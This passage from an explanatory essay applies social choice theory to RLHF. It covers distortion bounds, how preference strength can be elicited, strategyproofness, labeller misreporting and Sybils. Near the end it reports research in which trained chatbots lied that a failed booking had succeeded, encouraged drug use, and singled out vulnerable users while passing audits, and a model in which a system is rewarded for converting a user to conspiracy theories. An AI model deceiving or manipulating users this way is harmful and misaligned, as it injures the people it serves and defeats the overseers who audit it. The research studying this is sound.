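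The logistic curve flattens out as preferences get stronger, so strong preferences have less influence on the votes per unit of utility than weak ones. One person who prefers A by a full point picks it 99.3% of the time, 49 percentage points above an even split. Ten people who each prefer B by 0.1 have the same total utility at stake, but each picks B 62.2% of the time, which adds up to 122 points above an even split. Per unit of utility, the weak preferences have about two and a half times as much influence.

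If the chance of picking a response instead rose linearly with the difference in utility, the votes would give the average difference exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that for a curve of any other shape, two populations can produce the same votes and still differ in average utility. Asking the same person the same question many times would also work, but only if each answer were independent of the earlier ones, and people who remember their first answer will probably repeat it.

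Inferring strength of preference from noise in people's choices also involves an interpersonal comparison. The model has a single β, so it treats a person who often picks the less preferred response as someone who doesn't care much, when they may just be tired. A resident with a β of 2.5 and a utility difference of 0.8 has the same choice probabilities as one with a β of 5 and a difference of 0.4. We can't tell from their picks which of them has more at stake unless we assume that both choose equally carefully.

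### How much average utility a method can lose

A method that can't identify the best option might still find one that is nearly as good. Distortion measures how far the method can fall short. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver as little as half of the best achievable average utility.

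Gölz and colleagues analyse a model in which each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option on a finite list. The people are a random sample of the population, and each compares one or more random pairs of options, making noisy choices with the same β. The method takes these choices and outputs an option or a lottery over options. The number of people is unlimited, so any loss that remains comes from the kind of data, not the amount.

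The lower bound extends the evenly split example to many options. Suppose 19.9% of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 80.1% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. Every comparison is equally likely to go either way, whichever option is special, so the comparisons don't reveal which one it is. With 1,000 options, any method that relies on them must pick some option with probability at most 1 in 1,000. If that option is the special one, the method will almost certainly deliver an average utility of 0.080 when 0.199 was available.

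As the weak preferences get weaker and the shares adjust to keep every vote even, the ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is 2.53, so a method may deliver only 39% of the best average utility. With one comparison per person and a long list of options, no method can guarantee more. The table gives the bound for other values of β, and the range in which the distortion of RLHF must lie when nothing holds the model near its starting point (all arithmetic from the paper's formulas):

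| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for any method | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently. If someone always picks the better option, however slight its advantage, their choices don't show how large the advantage is. Without noise, the distortion of even the best lottery grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and the Borda rule's distortion is infinite.

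Gölz and colleagues suggest that a realistic value for β is about 4.6, at which people would pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The bound is then about 2.34, which they call "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". That may be true for a chatbot, but the guarantee is rather weak for a verifier. Even if a method worked exactly as designed, with unlimited data, the most anyone could promise for every population would be 43% of the achievable average utility.

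### Why Nash learning reaches the bound and RLHF doesn't

Nash learning looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, and its distortion equals the lower bound exactly. The proof is short. Gölz and colleagues first enclose the logistic curve between straight lines. At β = 5, this shows that for any options x and y,

share of people who pick x over y − 50% ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of x) − 0.493 × (average utility of y)

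The 1.25 comes from the curve's slope in the middle, where it is steepest, and the 0.493 from its average slope between differences of 0 and 1. The inequality also holds for lotteries. If x is the Nash policy and y is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival. The highest average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times the Nash policy's.

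RLHF follows the Borda rule in this setting, and a high Borda score shows only that an option does well against the list as a whole. People may never have compared it directly with the best option. The proof must therefore relate the two through the average option, and it loses a factor of 2.53 on each step, which gives the upper limit of 6.42. The true figure could be lower, but Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which it reaches at least 3.48. Most comparisons in these populations involve one particular option, so the Borda score mainly measures how often each of the others beats it.

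These results apply to public leaderboards as well as to training. Chatbot Arena shows users responses from two anonymous language models and ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit to the users' picks. By the same argument, another model on the list could give users several times as much utility on average as the top-ranked model. The risk is greater if some pairs appear far more often than others, and Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

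### Staying near the original model

Developers normally keep a language model close to its original version, so the fair benchmark is the best policy within the same distance of the original. Nash learning keeps its guarantee against this benchmark because it still does at least as well as every other policy within that distance. RLHF's distortion, however, can grow exponentially with β. DPO gives the same policy as RLHF in this theoretical model, so its distortion can grow the same way.

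An example adapted from the proof has three responses and β = 5. The utilities are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.960 |

C is by far the best response on average. A wins 3.7% of its comparisons with C, while B wins slightly more, 4.6%, because the small group that likes B likes it a great deal. If people compared A with B directly, 70% would pick A. But suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data include C, perhaps because the developer took most of the responses from another model. The fitted reward is then highest for C, then B, then A.

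This does no harm if training can steer the model to C. But if the original model almost never produces C, and the developer's limit stops training from making it common, only A and B are realistic options. RLHF then favours B, which has about a fifth of A's average utility. Nash learning would favour A, because it uses the comparison between A and B directly.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this result depends on the mismatch. It studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which means cutting off scores beyond a fixed limit. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to β times B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparison data and how often the original model produces it. If the data come from the original model, the distortion grows only in proportion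 to β, as it does for Nash learning, though perhaps with a larger constant. The earlier paper by Gölz and colleagues had left that case open. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. That seems a fair answer to the exponential result, and it means developers can usefully check whether the responses people compared resemble what the model writes. It doesn't affect the lower bound, which applies to every method, including RLHF with perfectly matched data.

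### What the ratios take for granted

These are all worst-case results, and real disagreements may often be milder. The lower bound, for example, comes from populations in which every vote is tied or nearly tied and people care either enormously or hardly at all.

In other respects the results are optimistic. They put everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, which presupposes interpersonal comparisons that nobody has justified. A ratio of two average utilities also needs a meaningful zero. In the evenly split example, the averages are 0.199 and 0.080, a ratio of 2.5. If we measure the same utilities from a lower zero, so that everyone's numbers rise by 0.5, the averages become 0.699 and 0.580 and the ratio falls to 1.2, although the loss is still 0.119 points.

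The upper limit of 1 matters even more, because without it there would be no bound. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two options and β = 1. Seventy percent of people prefer the first option by 1 point, and the other 30% prefer the second by a larger amount, M. The first option gets at least 51% of the picks whatever M is, so RLHF always ranks it higher. Its average utility is 2.3 points lower than the second's if M is 10, and 29.3 points lower if M is 100.

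Aouad and colleagues also derive how much the standard fit counts each person. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution. Each person's feature weights then count in proportion to how unpredictable their picks are, measured by the average of p(1 − p) over the compared pairs, where p is the probability that the person picks one of the two responses. Someone who picks 60–40 on every pair counts about 24 times as much as someone who picks 99–1.

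They conclude that the fit ignores people whose preferences are extremely strong, but their formula implies a weaker effect. Under their assumptions, a person's weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so the product of the two levels off at a fixed amount. The 30% in the example always keep their 30% of the votes, but they can't gain more influence by caring more.

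### Evidence from simulated people

Calculating the welfare loss requires people's utilities, which their comparisons leave out. Researchers can calculate it for simulated people, whose utilities they know, but not from real people's comparisons alone.

Aouad and colleagues did something close to this with "digital twins", simulated personas calibrated to real users. The standard fit differed from the simulated population's overall preferences 12% of the time. The angle between the feature weights it learned and the population's true average weights was 63°, where 0° would be a perfect match and 90° would mean no relation.

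The sign estimator, proposed in the same paper, reduced the disagreement to 8% and the angle to 41°. It chooses the scores that predict the most picks correctly, ignoring how confident each prediction is. In effect, it tries to agree with the majority on every pair. This provably gives the right ranking if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average. The symmetry fails when a minority with strong preferences faces a mildly opposed majority, so in the example with 70% and 30%, the sign estimator would make the same mistake as RLHF. But the simulation didn't assume symmetry, and the method still did better there.

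These percentages don't show how much utility anyone would lose. A fit that misranks 12% of pairs does little damage if the errors are all between responses of nearly equal value, but a lot if a few of them matter as much as the bus line one resident needs to reach dialysis. The result also depends on how well the personas represent the strength of real users' preferences, which is difficult to check for the same reason the simulation was necessary.

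### Asking about trade-offs

A developer could instead collect better data. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask how little extra information would be enough. They too assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the weights differ between people.

We can rebuild the two populations that voted 60–40 to see how this helps. The features are detail and warmth, and A has one more unit of detail than B.

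| | Majority's weights (detail, warmth) | Minority's weights (detail, warmth) |
|---|---|---|
| First population | 0.1, 0.995 | −0.9, 0.436 |
| Second population | 0.9, 0.436 | −0.1, 0.995 |

Both populations still vote 60–40 for more detail. But we can use warmth to measure how much people care about detail, by asking whether they would give up a unit of warmth for a unit of detail. Nobody in the first population would, while 60% of the second would.

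Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the average utility of every response if the questions cover every possible trade-off. This does not contradict the lower bound of 2.53, because their result also assumes that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, as they do in the table. Under this assumption, everyone has the same amount at stake overall, so a person who cares little about detail must care more about warmth.

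Someone who cared half as much about everything would give exactly the same answers, so a developer can't use people's comparisons to test the assumption that their utilities share a common scale. The assumption is a form of normalisation, and a developer who adopts it chooses the scale rather than discovering it in the data.

Covering every trade-off may also be difficult. The developer has to produce pairs of responses that differ in exactly the required way, and language models represent text with thousands of features. Ge and colleagues regard this as an engineering challenge. They show that the number of people needed grows only polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of features, but it could still be large.

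### Two comparisons from the same person

One comparison per person doesn't reveal how unequally people benefit, even under these assumptions. Imagine a population in which half the people want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares about warmth. In a second population, people are split over warmth in the same way and don't care about detail. Every comparison splits each population evenly, unless everyone in it is indifferent. A very detailed response has an average utility of zero in both populations, but it sharply divides the first and doesn't affect anyone in the second.

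Asking the same person two questions can show whether they care only about detail or only about warmth. Both questions offer more detail, but the first adds a little warmth and the second removes a little. People who care only about detail give the same answer to both, while people who care only about warmth give opposite answers. Each question still gets a 50–50 split on its own, so a developer can see the difference only by knowing which answers came from the same person.

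Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of weights in the population, even if people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. A developer could then calculate the product of people's utilities (if they are all positive), or their average minus a penalty for inequality. The developer still could not calculate the minimum utility, because a sample can miss the worst-off person.

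Developers can only use this if they record which answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't. Collecting more answers doesn't make up for this. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when everyone answers many questions, because both methods use only the overall share of votes on each pair. Storing an anonymous code for each person would take very little effort, though it would raise some privacy questions.

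### Best of three

Another approach is to show people three responses and ask for the best. In one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise vote is 50–50 in both populations. But when people choose the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does.

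When a person picks A from the options A, B and C, we learn that the same person prefers A to B and A to C. Halpern and colleagues cite a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026), who model choices as resulting from hidden utilities that vary across the population. If the model meets certain structural conditions, asking people to choose the best of three options instead of two makes those utilities almost completely identifiable.

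If everyone always picks their favourite, a choice from three options reveals only part of a person's ranking, and multiplying that person's utilities by 100 wouldn't change their choice. Inferring strengths of preference from choices therefore requires a model of how the two are related, and best-of-three questions can't confirm that the model is right for every person.

### Response times and stated intensity

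People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better for them and slowly when two are close. A website can record response times without asking users anything extra. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Federico Echenique and others on using these times to recover information about how strongly people prefer an option, which their choices alone don't show. In the first 60–40 population, the minority would probably answer faster than the majority, which would suggest that B is better on average.

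To infer utility from response speed, the developer must know how the two are related, and the relationship must be similar for different people. A slow answer may come from someone who is nearly indifferent, reads slowly or was interrupted. The developer could compare each person's times with their own average, which would show which questions matter most to that person, but not whether a typical question matters more to one person than to another.

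The simplest way to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another may be to ask them. Many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak, and people can answer that question much more easily than they can give a number. Suppose "strongly" means a difference in utility of at least 0.5. In the first population, nobody strongly prefers A and 40% strongly prefer B. In the second, 60% strongly prefer A and nobody strongly prefers B. Asking each person whether their preference is strong or weak is therefore enough to distinguish the two populations.

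Ge and colleagues prove that a single answer of this kind from each person determines the whole distribution of weights, for almost any threshold between 0 and 1. They need a somewhat stronger assumption about the questions, because the two responses must differ by a set amount as well as in a set direction. The threshold must also be the same for everybody. If the minority in the first population are reserved people who call a preference strong only when the difference exceeds 0.95, their answers will make their preferences look weak, and the developer will wrongly conclude that A is better. Anyone who understands how the answers affect the result can also call every preference strong.

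## How people and systems can manipulate the measured welfare

A resident who knows how the town will use the ratings can misreport their own to influence the result. Officials can change the result without anyone lying, by choosing which residents to ask and which budgets to ask about. For a system built to achieve a high score, changing how residents rate budgets may also be easier than improving the budget.

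### Exaggerating to win

With honest ratings, the roads have the highest sum, 17 points against 15 for the library and 12 for the buses. Ben's honest ratings are 3 for the roads, 6 for the library and 5 for the buses. If he instead reports 0, 10 and 0, the sums become 14, 19 and 7, so the library wins. Ben's utility rises from 3 to 6, while the town's true total falls from 17 to 15. Even if he only changes his rating for the roads from 3 to 0, the library wins by 15 to 14.

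Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 stops people from claiming a wider range than their neighbours, but they can still lie about the options in between. On that scale, honest ratings total 1.67 for the buses and 1.5 for each of the other two budgets, so the buses win, although they are Ana's worst option. She can't make the roads win, because she already gives them a 1 and the buses a 0. But if she claims to like the library as much as the roads, the library's total rises to 2 and it wins, which gives her a utility of 5 instead of 1. Rating the library 7 instead of her true 5 would also be enough, and would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

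If all three residents exaggerate as much as the 0–10 scale allows, each gives 10 to their favorite budget and 0 to the rest. Every budget then scores 10, and the ratings record only each resident's first choice, not how strongly they prefer it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few procedures are. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

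- The procedure always picks exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three options can win, depending on what people report.
- People may have any ranking of the options.

Every strategyproof procedure that meets these conditions is a dictatorship. One particular person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

Gibbard's version also covers ratings and any other kind of answer, so asking for points instead of rankings doesn't prevent manipulation. One proof uses Arrow's theorem. To compare two budgets, we move both to the top of everyone's list, keep each person's order of the two, and see which one wins. If nobody can gain by lying, these comparisons form a social ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

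The theorem shows only that under any other procedure, somebody could gain from a lie in some situation, not how often that happens. To gain from lying, Ben needs a rough idea of how Ana and Chloe will answer, and in a town of 100,000 his lie would almost never change the result. An organised group of residents, or a labeller who provides a large share of the data, has more to gain.

Relaxing a condition can remove the incentive to lie. If only two budgets are possible, nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote. Restricting the range of possible preferences can also work. Suppose the town only has to choose the library's weekly hours, and each resident likes a schedule less the further it is from their ideal. Ana's ideal is 20 hours, Chloe's is 30 and Ben's is 40. If the town takes the average, Ben can report 70 and get exactly the 40 he wants. If it takes the median, the result is 30 as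 long as Ben reports at least 30, and reporting less would move it further from his ideal.

### Picking one resident at random

A random dictatorship draws one resident by lot and adopts that person's favourite budget. Residents gain nothing by lying, because their answer matters only if they are drawn, and then they get the budget they named. Gibbard proved in 1977 that no other procedure is strategyproof, even when chance is allowed, if people may have any preferences over three or more options and the procedure must choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first.

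The town chooses the roads if Ana is drawn, the library if Ben is drawn and the buses if Chloe is drawn. The expected total utility is (17 + 15 + 12)/3 = 14.67, compared with 17 for the best budget. Making the rule strategyproof therefore lowers the expected total by 2.33 points, or 14%.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the random dictatorship, since the town gets 17 only if people answer honestly. After Ben's lie it gets 15. If everyone exaggerates fully and the town breaks the three-way tie by lot, it gets 14.67, the same as from the random dictatorship. The random dictatorship gives residents no reason to lie, but here it produces no more welfare than choosing a budget at random without asking anyone. The three residents have different favourites, so drawing a resident is the same as drawing a budget.

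### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make honest reporting each person's best strategy while still letting the town choose the option with the highest total utility. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, each person pays for the loss that their report causes everyone else. Suppose for now that one point of utility is worth one unit of money to everybody. Without Ana, the town would choose the buses, which give Ben and Chloe 11 points in total. Her report changes the choice to the roads, which give them 8, so she pays 3. Ben and Chloe pay nothing, because removing either of them wouldn't change the result.

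If Ben exaggerates, he gets the library but lowers Ana and Chloe's combined total from 14 points to 9, so he pays 5. His net gain is 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 3 he gets by being honest. In general, lying can't leave Ben better off, because his utility minus his payment equals his own utility from the chosen budget, plus the others' reported utility from it, minus an amount he can't affect. He therefore wants the budget with the highest sum of his own utility and the others' reported utility, and the town picks that budget if he tells the truth.

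*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group reports its size and a reward model for its preferences, and training maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The paper proves that, without payments, a group can gain by misreporting even if the company normalises all the reward models. If a group places some value on every response and prefers some to others, it gains by understating the value of the one it likes least, whatever the other groups report. With a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, every group does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly.

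They tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on two tasks. In one, a group that wanted harmless answers competed with a group that wanted humorous ones. Without payments, a group could gain by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. With payments, a group got the highest utility by reporting honestly in every case they report. To save computation, they chose from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each group's report.

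Computing a group's payment exactly requires training another model without that group, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints from the main run, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which preserves it but can make some payments negative. The method also works only when the score is a sum across groups, not a product or a minimum.

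For a town, the larger problem is that VCG payments lead people to report truthfully how much they would pay for each budget, rather than how much utility it would give them. If a dollar is again worth 0.04 points to Ana and 0.01 to Ben and Chloe, the library and the buses are each worth $1,125 to the residents and the roads $1,025. Everyone would bid honestly, and the roads would come last despite having the highest total utility.

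### Labellers who misreport

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without payments when the people whose comparisons train a model, called labellers, care about the result. It models each labeller's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features. A dishonest labeller answers every comparison as someone with different weights would.

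In one of their examples, two labellers choose between two responses that differ in two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, both with a weight of 1. Response A has half a unit of each, and response B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. A has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75. But if the first labeller, who is indifferent to warmth, pretends to dislike it, with a weight of −1, the reported weights on warmth cancel out and B wins. The first labeller's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

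In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can destroy nearly all the welfare that one published method would otherwise achieve. The method estimates each labeller's weights and maximises a cautious estimate of their total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove, using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that with k labellers any strategyproof method may deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. For example, suppose that each of 100 labellers has a private favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and that a compromise is worth 0.9 to everybody. The compromise has a total utility of 90, but a dictator (a labeller who alone decides the outcome) would choose their private favourite, which has a total of 1.

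They get around this limit with extra assumptions and a method based on medians:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that there is a limit on how much a labeller can gain by lying. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. This guarantee requires the comparisons to cover every policy a lie could bring about, whereas standard guarantees only require them to cover the best policy.

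The main extra assumption is that the system can set each feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing warmth. With perfect estimates, the method then amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so lying doesn't help. A town can't use it to divide a fixed budget, since money spent on roads isn't available for the library.

The method approaches the highest total welfare as labellers and comparisons increase, if the median weight also approaches the average weight. That assumption is reasonable if people's weights are spread symmetrically. But in the college chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant raises average utility by 9.2 points while the median student loses 1 point, no matter how many students take part. Like a majority vote, the median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel.

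### Voting on each question separately

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for strategyproof rules for cases where every decision is between two options. They too assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. They summarise a system by its "impact", which is how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver than coin tosses would.

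Suppose a chatbot faces one question with two possible answers, one with an extra unit of detail. If it gives the more detailed answer 80% of the time, its impact on detail, compared with choosing by coin toss, is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Someone with a weight of 2 on detail gains 0.6, and someone with a weight of −1 loses 0.3. With many questions, the impact on each feature is the average over all of them. A person's welfare depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way, but it is simply the sum of their weight on each feature multiplied by the impact on that feature. Finding the system with the highest total welfare is therefore a standard linear optimisation problem over the set of possible impacts, called impact space.

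Settling each question by a vote is provably strategyproof if everyone picks a side and gaining support never makes a side less likely to win. Voters can't exaggerate, because only the side they pick counts. Random dictatorship is a special case, in which the system gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The other voting rules of this kind don't contradict Gibbard's result about lotteries, because that result assumes people can have any preferences, and weighted sums allow only some.

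A developer can usually build the lottery into a single model whose varied answers give everyone the same expected welfare as drawing a person for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF does roughly this, and is strategyproof (labellers cannot gain by lying), when labellers answer consistently and the training questions match those the model later faces. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that labellers can gain by lying because they studied methods that choose the policy with the highest estimated welfare, and a lie about one feature can change which policy that is. The proof of strategyproofness requires a model that reproduces the split in the votes, so it no longer applies if a developer then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses, as is usual.

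Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the price of random dictatorship on four sets of real choices. People had chosen which patient should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, which language model response they preferred, and which group of characters to save in trolley problems, where a vehicle must hit one of two groups. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and assumed that the system would face the same questions people had answered.

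| Decision | Accuracy of the fitted weights on new choices | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In theory the loss has no limit, because a small group might care enormously about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. These datasets contained no such case.

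Each percentage is the share of the improvement over a coin toss that is lost. Random dictatorship would lose 100% in the three-resident town, where it does no better than picking a budget at random. The figure for trolley problems is uncertain, since weights that predict 60% of a person's choices are only modestly better than guessing. Adding squared features clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys, where it barely changed the welfare results. The tests measure how much welfare is lost to strategyproofness if people's fitted weights are their true ones, but not how much people would lie, since nobody in them had to choose between these rules.

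### What can reveal a false report

A verifier usually can't identify a lie from the answers alone. Ben's 0 for the roads is what an honest resident who hated that budget would also report. The dishonest labellers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model are even harder to catch, because their answers have the same statistical pattern as those of an honest person with different weights. More comparisons would only make the estimate of the false weights more precise.

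The town can sometimes detect exaggeration by looking at many people's answers together. If the share of 0s and 10s jumps after the town publishes its formula, some residents are probably exaggerating. The town could also survey a random half of residents before it announces the formula and the other half afterwards. A difference between the halves would show that people had changed their answers, but not which people or how they would have answered honestly.

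Checking the procedure is easier. A proof that a rule is strategyproof holds for every set of utilities within its assumptions, so the verifier doesn't need to know anyone's utilities. For a rule that isn't strategyproof, the verifier can assume the reports are true and calculate how much each person could have gained by changing theirs. In the town, this would show that Ben could gain 3 points under the sum.

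### Choosing who answers

A survey that includes two people like Ben for every one like Ana and one like Chloe has the same effect as doubling Ben's utilities, so the library wins even though every answer is honest. Whoever recruits the sample can therefore choose the weights in the social welfare function, even if the published formula weights everyone equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues make this point about RLHF, where the makeup of the labeller pool determines how much each kind of preference counts.

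They also prove that a developer who decides whose labels count on which questions can make the fitted model match any weighted average of the participants' preferences, even one that counts only a single person. In the ideal case, the model then fits its training data perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the developer weighted people fairly.

Ben can do the same by registering twice. Security researchers call such fake identities Sybils, and strategyproofness doesn't protect a rule against them. In a random dictatorship, a second account raises Ben's chance of being drawn from one third to one half. Under VCG, it can get him the library for free. If both of his accounts report 0, 10 and 0, the library wins by 29 points to 14. Removing either account alone wouldn't change the result, so neither pays anything. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers a group that overstates its size,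 but not one that registers as two groups.

This kind of manipulation is easier to detect than false reports, because records can show what happened. The town can compare the sample with the census, check accounts against a list of residents and recalculate the result with different weights. These checks only cover what the records contain, so a sample could match the population in age, income and neighbourhood and still include too many people who love libraries.

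Another possible check is to remove each participant's data, retrain the model and measure how everyone else's welfare changes. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated these effects separately from two random halves of each person's comparisons. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.90 for kidneys, 0.39 for language-model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The kidney data had about 480 comparisons per person and the other two datasets had fewer than 70, so this check may need far more answers from each person than developers usually collect.

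### Choosing the options

An official who wants the library can leave the roads off the list. The library then has the highest sum, so even a planner with a perfect guarantee of welfare alignment would choose it.

Whoever sets the order of votes can also choose the budget, because the residents' majority preferences form a cycle (the roads beat the library, the library beats the buses, and the buses beat the roads). Suppose the council puts two budgets to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between the library and the buses, the roads win the second. If it is between the roads and the library, the buses win the second, and if it is between the roads and the buses, the library wins the second.

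In RLHF, a language model usually writes the responses that people compare. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the number of versions of an answer that reach the labellers depends on how developers sample and filter them as well as on what people want. Near-copies can change the ranking by accident, so a developer could also add them on purpose. A verifier with a complete log could rerun the calculation without the near-copies or with the votes in every order, and report whether the result changes. These checks can't account for a good option that nobody proposed, because it won't be in the log.

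### Systems that change what people want

Suppose the town's system also writes the messages that residents receive about the budget. If it persuaded Ben that he hardly needs a library, so that he rated the roads budget 7 instead of 3, the measured total would rise from 17 to 21 without anyone lying or any official tampering with the survey. None of the three budgets can reach 21 with the residents' current preferences.

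*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of repeated decisions by adding the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The same person can then score the same event differently at different times.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. By his original preferences, the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure +100. The loss and the gain cancel out after two steps, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment over three or more steps does best by converting him, although the original Bob would never have wanted this.

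They prove a more general version for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Any loss in score from changing the person occurs only once, while the gain continues for the rest of the period the system plans for.

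Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets an immediate reaction but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that treat changing preferences differently, and find that each either still rewards some unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. There is a separate dispute over which of a person's preferences should have authority.

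In RLHF, people rate a response after reading it, so even a single response can score higher because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides a mistake. The response may affect only the ratings they report and leave their preferences unchanged.

### Experiments with trained models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce manipulative behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

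In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

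The researchers then made only some of the simulated users in the second setting vulnerable. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average satisfaction would look excellent, and a random audit of 100 conversations would usually include only a few vulnerable users and would include none 13% of the time.

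The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing in safety training improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Because the experiment used simulated users, it can't measure how many real users reward harmful advice. The researchers set the conditions under which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment does show that a verifier looking for targeted manipulation has to test the system on the people it might target, since an average over all users can hide the manipulation.

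### Measuring changes in real people

Evidence from real users is mixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had talked with a language model placed more weight on personal goals than a control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale. Three different language models had similar effects. By the next phase of the experiment, the differences from the control group had shrunk almost to zero. People's opinions of the models didn't predict whose values had changed, so a verifier can't rely on asking users whether the system seemed manipulative.

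*PRISM-X* (2026) found that preferences were largely stable over a longer period. In 2023 participants wrote down how they wanted AI models to behave, and in September 2025 the researchers showed them what they had written. Although 76% now used the models more often, 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence that ordinary use doesn't quickly change such preferences. But people may readily agree with their own words, and preferences about how a chatbot behaves may be more stable than preferences about a town's budget.

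The two results also show why the timing of a survey matters. A town that surveys residents right after they use its system may mistake a passing effect for a lasting preference, but a town that waits two years could miss a temporary shift that decided a vote.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing people if their preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. A randomised trial can estimate this difference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes one from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher wellbeing. Researchers could not have found these effects by surveying only people who still used Facebook.

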